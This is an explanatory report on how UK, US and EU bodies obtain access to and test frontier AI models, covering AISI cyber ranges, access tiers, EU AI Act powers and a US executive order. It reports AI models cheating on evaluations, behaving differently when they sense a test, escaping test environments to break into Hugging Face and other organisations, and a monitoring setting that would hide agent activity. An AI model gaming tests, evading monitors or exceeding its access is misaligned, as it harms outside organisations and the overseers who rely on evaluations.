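# UK, US and EU coordination on access to AI models and on testing them

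## What are access and testing, and why would three governments coordinate them?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. Most frontier models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The European Union also depends on foreign developers.

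The UK, US and EU each have a public body that examines AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, tests models but is not a regulator. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards agency inside the Commerce Department. It also tests models by agreement with their developers, and the wider federal review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary too. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It is the only one of the three that can legally require a company to provide documents or the model itself.

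### What a test involves

An evaluation can be almost anything that measures the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one example. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines on four subnetworks, and arranged weaknesses in it so that each one leads to the next. The model starts with a foothold in the network and gets no human help after that. To succeed, it must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

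Those numbers depend on the tester as well as the model. Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into drawing out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. AISI let each attempt run to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes), and scores were still rising at that limit. A tester who allowed a tenth as many tokens would have judged the model less capable. Failures are therefore harder to interpret than successes, because the tester may only have stopped too soon. Successes need checking too, since AISI reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

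Results also depend on which version of a model is tested. In AISI's tests, a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to finish. The simulation was easier to attack than most real networks because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

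It then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build and has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 out of 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. AISI ran these tests on a pre-release version with the cyber safeguards switched off, which OpenAI does not offer to the public.

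### Three kinds of access

User access means that people, companies and agencies in a country can use a model. Testing access means that an outside evaluator may run experiments on the model, often before release. Inspection access means that a regulator has the right to obtain documents, or the model itself, to check compliance with the law. People often use "access" for all three, but a country can have one without the others.

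A government can have access to test a model that its public cannot use, as Britain did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept the model from the public in April 2026 because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws across the world's networks. Britain's AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The EU had no copy to test, although its AI Act included inspection provisions.

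Later that year, the pressure was on testing access instead. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, and that it dropped the request in October. The reported request applied to government testing before release, not to British customers' access afterwards.

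A regulator that finds a breach during an inspection can order a remedy. A testing institute can publish its findings or share them privately with the developer, but it can't require the developer to act on them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes this point about Britain, where voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to models or any action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

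### How deep a tester can look

How much a tester can learn about a model depends on what access they have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the limits of black-box access, in which the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Almost all outside audits of the leading models worked this way at the time. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures that only an unusual input triggers. They also cannot examine a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. The paper compares the auditor's position to judging a piece of software without being able to read or change its code.

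Testers with black-box access can still find a good deal, particularly if they get more than the public product. The public product's safeguards hide what the model could do without them, and its query limits can leave too few results for sound statistics. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, therefore recommend giving testers a "helpful-only" version, one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. If a model refuses to write an attack program, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have written one. Testing the helpful-only version shows whether it could, which matters because users do find ways around refusals. Testers still need the ordinary version to measure how well the safeguards work.

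Testers can also be given access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before an answer. This helps them distinguish a real inability from a refusal or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). It can also show that the model has noticed the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages in which the model speculated that it was being evaluated, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who can only send questions and read answers cannot make these edits, and so cannot tell how much of a good result comes from the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

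Reading the text is not enough if the model can recognise a test without writing so. White-box access opens the model's internal workings: its weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (its internal states while producing an answer) and its gradients, which show how a small change would alter the output. When Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% in the written reasoning. Apollo Research carries out evaluations of this kind and stands to gain from deeper access, but these figures, which also support the case for such access, come from developers' own work or from work done with them. White-box access also lets testers search for failures automatically, and retrain the model to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that safety training suppressed. Partial, or grey-box, access might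 show the probability the model gives to each possible next word, from which a tester can estimate a failure rate with fewer samples.

Another kind of access is to internal documents about how the model is made and used. Training records show which hazardous subjects the model was trained on, and the company's own test results show what it looked for and what it left out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a problem that an outsider would be unlikely to find without internal access. In March 2026, an evaluator from the non-profit METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found that changing a single setting would make the system misclassify the activity of internal AI agents, so the monitors would probably miss much of it.

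Few testers get this much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* found in January 2026 that most had only black-box access, and that AISI and CAISI were among the minority allowed somewhat more. That month, Charnock and colleagues wrote that they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. Testers also get little time. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign and follow to show compliance with the AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In under three weeks, evaluators can usually run existing tests but cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed. Extra documents also help little if evaluators don't have time to read them.

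The terms for describing a tester's access are not standardised. The ability to retrain a model on custom data is white-box access in Casper and colleagues' scheme and grey-box access in the 2026 taxonomy, while *Frontier AI Auditing* lists it with documents and source code as "outside-the-box" access. Two institutes that both report grey-box testing could therefore have done quite different things. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, recommends one shared set of access tiers in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*.

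### The case for coordination, and the case against

Governments can coordinate more or less closely. Under harmonisation, several jurisdictions adopt the same rules or standards. Under mutual recognition, each side accepts tests by the other's approved bodies, though their rules may still differ. Under reliance, a regulator uses another authority's findings as evidence but makes its own decision.

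The simplest argument for any of these forms of coordination is that they would save work. Developers must assign staff to each outside evaluation, and few organisations are qualified to carry one out. If AISI, CAISI and the AI Office each took 20 business days, one after another, testing would take twelve weeks. Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones changed in much less time. A developer facing that delay has a strong reason to give each tester only a few days, or to leave one out.

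Security is a second reason to coordinate. Every evaluator with privileged access is another place from which a model, or knowledge of its weak points, can leak. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* highlights two ordinary risks from the think tank's work: stolen credentials, and evaluators who keep their access after they stop needing it. The ability to alter a model's internals is rarer but more dangerous, because an intruder could use it to corrupt the model's behaviour undetected. Accidents can also happen during testing. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Common security rules would help reduce these risks, as would keeping fewer copies of the most dangerous versions of models.

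Governments that test separately can also reach conflicting verdicts. Testers differ in the threats they consider and the scores they count as a pass, so much so that *Frontier AI Auditing* calls comparisons between assessments "difficult or meaningless". Verdicts can easily conflict even within one institute, as the two sets of results on The Last Ones show. If Britain had tested the first checkpoint and the United States the second, one government would have reported success in 30% of attempts and the other in 60%, both correctly, and a developer could have quoted whichever suited it.

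Gaps between the regimes are harder to see than conflicts, because in a gap no authority issues a verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* rates the EU's Code of Practice as fully covering deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour, and the state laws of California and New York as covering each only in part. The Commons committee lists ten gaps, one of which is that Britain has no mandatory incident reporting. One authority may therefore learn of a risk that the others never hear about.

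One argument against coordination is that a flawed shared test would mislead all three governments. Test awareness makes this a practical concern, because a model that recognises a shared black-box test could look safe to all of them. Wider use also gives developers more chance to learn the test and tune their models to it. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning, because too much self-certification and deference let commercial pressure override safety. The deference in that case was to the manufacturer, and mutual recognition could add a second layer, with one government trusting another that had trusted the company.

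Critics may also fear that coordination would pull all three toward the weakest standard. Any shared arrangement has to work for Britain and the United States, whose testers depend on what developers will agree to, and developers will most easily agree to short periods of black-box access. The EU might then find it awkward to ask for its 20 days. A common minimum need not become a maximum, but developers could cite it when anyone asked for more.

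These objections are strongest against a common test or a common verdict. They are much weaker against common names for the levels of access, common security rules, or an agreement on who holds which version of a model and for how long. Duplicated testing can also be useful. AISI's results varied widely with the budget and the model version, so a second institute using its own prompts and tools may find a capability that the first one missed.

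## What does the European Union require, and what can it inspect?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act became law in 2024 and covers both AI systems and the models inside them. The rules for a system depend on what it is used for, so a program that sorts job applications is subject to more requirements than a spam filter. The rules for general-purpose AI models apply regardless of how customers use the model. They cover any company that places one on the EU market, so OpenAI and Anthropic have the same duties in Europe as the French developer Mistral.

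Those duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and, for those built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The amendment did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

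### How a model enters the systemic-risk category

The Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about twelve days to perform that many.

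Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power long in advance, so they usually know before training ends that a model will meet the condition. The Commission therefore expects notice when a company knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept that argument.

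The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel's rules require at least a simple majority for an alert. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. For models that run AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive.

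Designation matters because training computation is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. A model can achieve more when it uses more computation on a task, as AISI's cyber tests showed, but that computation does not count towards the threshold. A developer could therefore stay under 10^25 operations and still offer a dangerous model.

### What the developer must do

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on its model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 54 also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

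Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. The first requires them to evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The second requires them to assess and reduce possible systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. The Commission's examples of these risks include cyberattacks, disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, models that escape human control, large-scale manipulation of people, and harm to fundamental rights.

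Developers must also protect the model and the hardware it is stored on from attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act doesn't set a reporting deadline in days, but under the Code of Practice, signatories should make a first report within two days of learning that their model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

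Article 55 does not require an outside evaluator, so a developer could do all its testing itself and still meet the Act's literal requirements. The expectation that outsiders will test the model comes from the Code. The Act also does not require a developer to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code, which was published in July 2025. A company may rely on it to show compliance until European technical standards are ready, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it meets the same duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

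Under the safety and security chapter, a developer should have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, technical skill and adequate security of their own. A developer may do without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has already been through the full assessment, or if it searched early, for example with a public call, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

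Both exceptions could cover many releases. Developers release new versions every few months, and each developer is the first to compare its new model with its old one. But small updates can matter. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated network twice as often as the earlier one, so Anthropic could hardly have called it similarly safe for cyber risk. The exception for a failed search may be easier to use, because so few organisations can do this work.

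The Code also provides for testing after release. Signatories should give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not train their models on the evaluators' questions without permission. These terms would give testers much of what Charnock and colleagues recommend, but only after the model's public release.

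A signatory must give the AI Office a full report on a model's risks by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version first. The Office may therefore first read about those risks on the day customers start using the model.

Another weakness is that the Code leaves many judgements to developers. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This choice was cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but another company could count refusals as failures, which would make its model look much safer. The paper proposes that the AI Office publish a list of such choices and require each developer to state what it decided. This would make reports easier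 to compare without forcing every company to use the same method.

### From a request for documents to a fine

The AI Office has held technical compliance dialogues with developers since 2025. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reports that these remain its main tool, and that the Office reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The Commission's first formal power is to request information. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation that a developer keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about what a model can do and how its developer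 trained it.

The European Commission's consolidated *Article 92* allows the Commission to evaluate a model, after consulting a board of member-state representatives, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the EU, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. In either case, it can request access through an application programming interface (API), the connection that customers' software uses, or through "further appropriate technical means", including source code.

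The European Commission spelled out those means of access on 20 July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It lists the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is answering. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees have. The Commission may set minimum connection speeds, and the developer must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. That seems to rule out the query limits and built-in refusals that hamper testers who use the public product.

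The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests. This prevents the developer from seeing the questions and correcting the answers to them, which is one of the problems that Casper and colleagues described. On paper, these powers go well beyond the access that AISI and CAISI get by agreement.

Under the regulation, the Commission's access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify the means, conditions and deadline in a formal decision, so it cannot routinely collect model weights. The regulation sets no minimum length for an evaluation. It took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers did.

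Once it has found a problem, the Commission can use Article 93 to ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the text that legislators adopted in 2024, it can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission therefore needs to be able to test models, or hire people who can, before it can make that request. If a developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding.

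Fines can reach €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules on models, refusing access, ignoring a requested measure or giving misleading information. It must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court.

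### Can the Commission test a model before release?

Some press reports say that the European Commission can test AI models before release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists evaluation before release among the powers that began in August. The text of the AI Act is less clear. Article 92 gives the Commission access to a "general-purpose AI model". The legal definition of that term, printed alongside the article on artificialintelligenceact.eu (*Article 92*), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On a literal reading, an unreleased model is not yet a general-purpose AI model, so the Commission has no right to test it.

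The market in question is the EU's, so a developer that launched a model in the United States but not in Europe could make the same argument, even if millions of Americans were already using the model.

Other parts of the law make little sense unless some duties start before a model reaches the market. Developers must notify the Commission during training, and Article 55 covers risks that arise from development. The Act's preamble says developers should evaluate a model before first placing it on the market. In its 2025 guidelines for providers, the Commission treats a model's life as starting with the main training run and warns companies outside the Code that they may face more requests for information and access throughout that life. The guidelines show how the Commission reads the Act but do not bind the EU's courts.

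The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. This power could apply before a model is released, and the Commission can use it before opening formal proceedings. The order would not give the Commission a copy of the model to test, and an implementing regulation cannot create powers that the Act lacks.

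The Commission can learn about a model before its release and might be able to block the release. The Commission's right to test a model before release is doubtful, and no court has ruled on it. The EU may depend on developers' cooperation for pre-release testing almost as much as Britain does.

### The summer incidents and the first requests

Two sets of incidents in the summer of 2026 made the legal question urgent. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment in July. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the evaluation they were taking.

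*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 agents escaped OpenAI's controls and downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. On 1 October OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations whose systems its agents may have entered.

Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three escapes, according to Faisal. Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model had between them gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the models with internet access when they should have been isolated.

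The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) describes questions on copyright sent to more than 30 companies, and questions on security sent to selected developers of the most advanced models. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports extra questions about Article 55 for models with systemic risk.

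The security questions covered how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model. The Office also asked what access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

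OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The date of those requests is uncertain. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, places them in October, and Faisal gives 14 October, but Virkkunen spoke publicly that day of requests the Office had already sent.

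As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU, and the answer could be important to its legal case.

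### Does the Act cover a model used only inside a company?

Lawyers who doubt that the Act applies point to Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. Both sets of incidents happened during tests. The preamble also supports their view, since it states that the duties on models should not apply to a model used purely for a company's internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. For this reason, the New York Times called the Hugging Face breach a murky area for enforcement, according to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

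According to Faisal, Commission officials instead think the exemption stops protecting a test once an escaped agent causes harm outside the laboratory, for example to Hugging Face's users in the EU. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support, because it requires developers to address risks that arise from a model's development.

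The lawyers' reading fits the wording better, at least for unreleased models. The research exemption in Article 2(8) has no exception for research that causes harm elsewhere. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that breaks out of a test by accident hardly fits that definition. The officials' view is more appealing as policy, because a law against systemic risk would be weak if it did not cover a model that was already attacking other companies.

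The Commission may not need to win that argument, because the exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the market, not tests of a model already on sale in the EU. Faisal describes just one of Anthropic's three models as unreleased. If customers in the EU could already buy Claude Opus 4.7 when it escaped, the Commission could build a case on that incident alone. The same question of timing applies to each of OpenAI's models.

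In a case of that kind, a company could build a very capable model, use it for its own research without ever selling it, and have no obligations to the EU, even if the model were more dangerous than anything on the market. Much would depend on what counts as "essential" to a product. If an internal model writes most of the code for a company's products, the Commission could argue that the company cannot provide those products without it.

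### Staff and testing capacity

Published figures for the AI Office's staff vary because they count different groups. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) counts 71 across the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027.

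Seventy-one people is a small number for the task. The Office's first requests went to more than 30 companies, which leaves about two staff members per company to read its reply, prepare a possible case against it and do all their other work. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said after the summer's incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

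Reading documents is also easier than testing models. AISI needed five months to build its hardest cyber test, and the AI Office would have to build its own tests, borrow them or pay others to run them. It has not yet shown in public that it can do this. An evaluation with employee-level access would also need secure facilities and people who know how to work with a frontier model's weights. The Commission's spokesperson said in December that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, so it had not yet used its power to examine either company's models over the incidents.

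The Office does have help. In July 2026 it appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. His duties include model testing. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic has offered access to Mythos, supports the Commission's cybersecurity unit. The scientific panel includes several people whose job is evaluating frontier models, and the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* records a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

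The Commission can appoint panel members directly to carry out an evaluation, or choose other experts through an open call. It must first check their independence, including any contracts they had with the developer or its competitors in the previous 12 months. This could be difficult, because the people who know most about testing frontier models have often learned it by working with the companies that make them. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, sits on the panel and runs Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic. The rules do not automatically exclude someone in his position, but the Commission must take such ties into account, and the developer can object to the appointment.

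## What does the United States ask of developers?

No US federal statute requires developers to submit frontier models for testing, so federal agencies have to ask for access. CAISI has agreements with five companies, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate voluntary review. That review gives a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. California and New York have passed their own laws, which mostly concern disclosure.

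### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three officials 60 days to set up the review. They were the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) acting through the NSA's director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks.

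The officials had to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The threshold is secret too, although agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order's test is narrower than the EU's category of systemic risk because it excludes a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

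The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read literally, the phrase refers to the choice of threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to also cover the decision on each model. This is probably the practice, since the order gives nobody else the job of designating models.

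Section 3 also called for a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model they are building counts as covered. Developers can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model. The order sets no minimum time between that point and a public launch, although press reports often describe the 30 days as a review before public release. The partners' early access is meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need such help. Defenders who get a model first can use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers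 can use it to exploit them.

The order does not specify what should happen if the agencies decide that a model is too dangerous to release, or how much access to models they should have. Letting the agencies send questions to a model and giving them a full copy of its weights would both count as "access". The European Commission's implementing regulation is much more specific about access.

The order's 30 calendar days contain 21 or 22 working days, close to the 20 in the EU's Code of Practice. But the 30 days are a maximum, so a developer who gave the NSA a week would still comply.

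An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign in May, allowed a much longer window of "up to 90 days". This would have given testers more time to design new tests for an unfamiliar model. Section 3 of that draft, printed in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, was otherwise almost word for word the same.

Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This promise is limited because it applies only to that section, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who thought the review had become compulsory could not sue under the no-licensing clause.

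### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through it with selected companies. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that there was no plan to publish it.

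The order makes the cyber benchmark classified, but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official defended not publicizing the framework: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to ...".

The public knows about the framework through people briefed at those meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. The government would store the models it receives in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and keep detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part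 in the review.

The exclusion of open models is hard to reconcile with the order's purpose, because attackers can download an open model as easily as defenders can, and nobody can withdraw it after its release. The exclusion may be a concession to companies that favour open models, such as the chipmaker Nvidia, whose staff attended the August meetings. It also limits the harm that the review could do to small developers. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, gives developers of models in its most capable category the same evaluation and security duties whether their models are open or closed.

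Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they plan to release. This avoids the problem AISI had with the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. But a developer who learns of a serious problem in a nearly finished model has little time to fix it and a strong commercial reason to launch on schedule.

Critics have objected to the secrecy more than to the review itself. In September, a coalition of more than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, so the largest companies knew rules that their competitors did not. By then, federal agencies also faced a lawsuit over how little they had disclosed, according to Hale (2026) in *Federal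 agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, describes an October letter in which two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the framework.

Despite these efforts, the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists questions that outsiders still could not answer, including which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

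### CAISI's agreements and the NSA's role

CAISI was testing models by agreement well before the order. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

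The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and to do joint research with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time it was published, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. CAISI assesses capabilities and risks that bear on national security, and compares American models with foreign ones. Developers frequently give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of access.

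Experts from other agencies can join CAISI's evaluations through its TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. So on paper, the NSA could already take part in testing models from these five companies without a new executive order. The order gave the NSA authority over the threshold and set up a process that other developers can join.

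In the May announcement, NIST called CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing. Four weeks later, the order gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. They must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, when they design the review, but the order does not list Commerce or NIST among the offices that the NSA's director must consult about the threshold. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

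The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reports that one CAISI director lost the job within days of being hired in April and that his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

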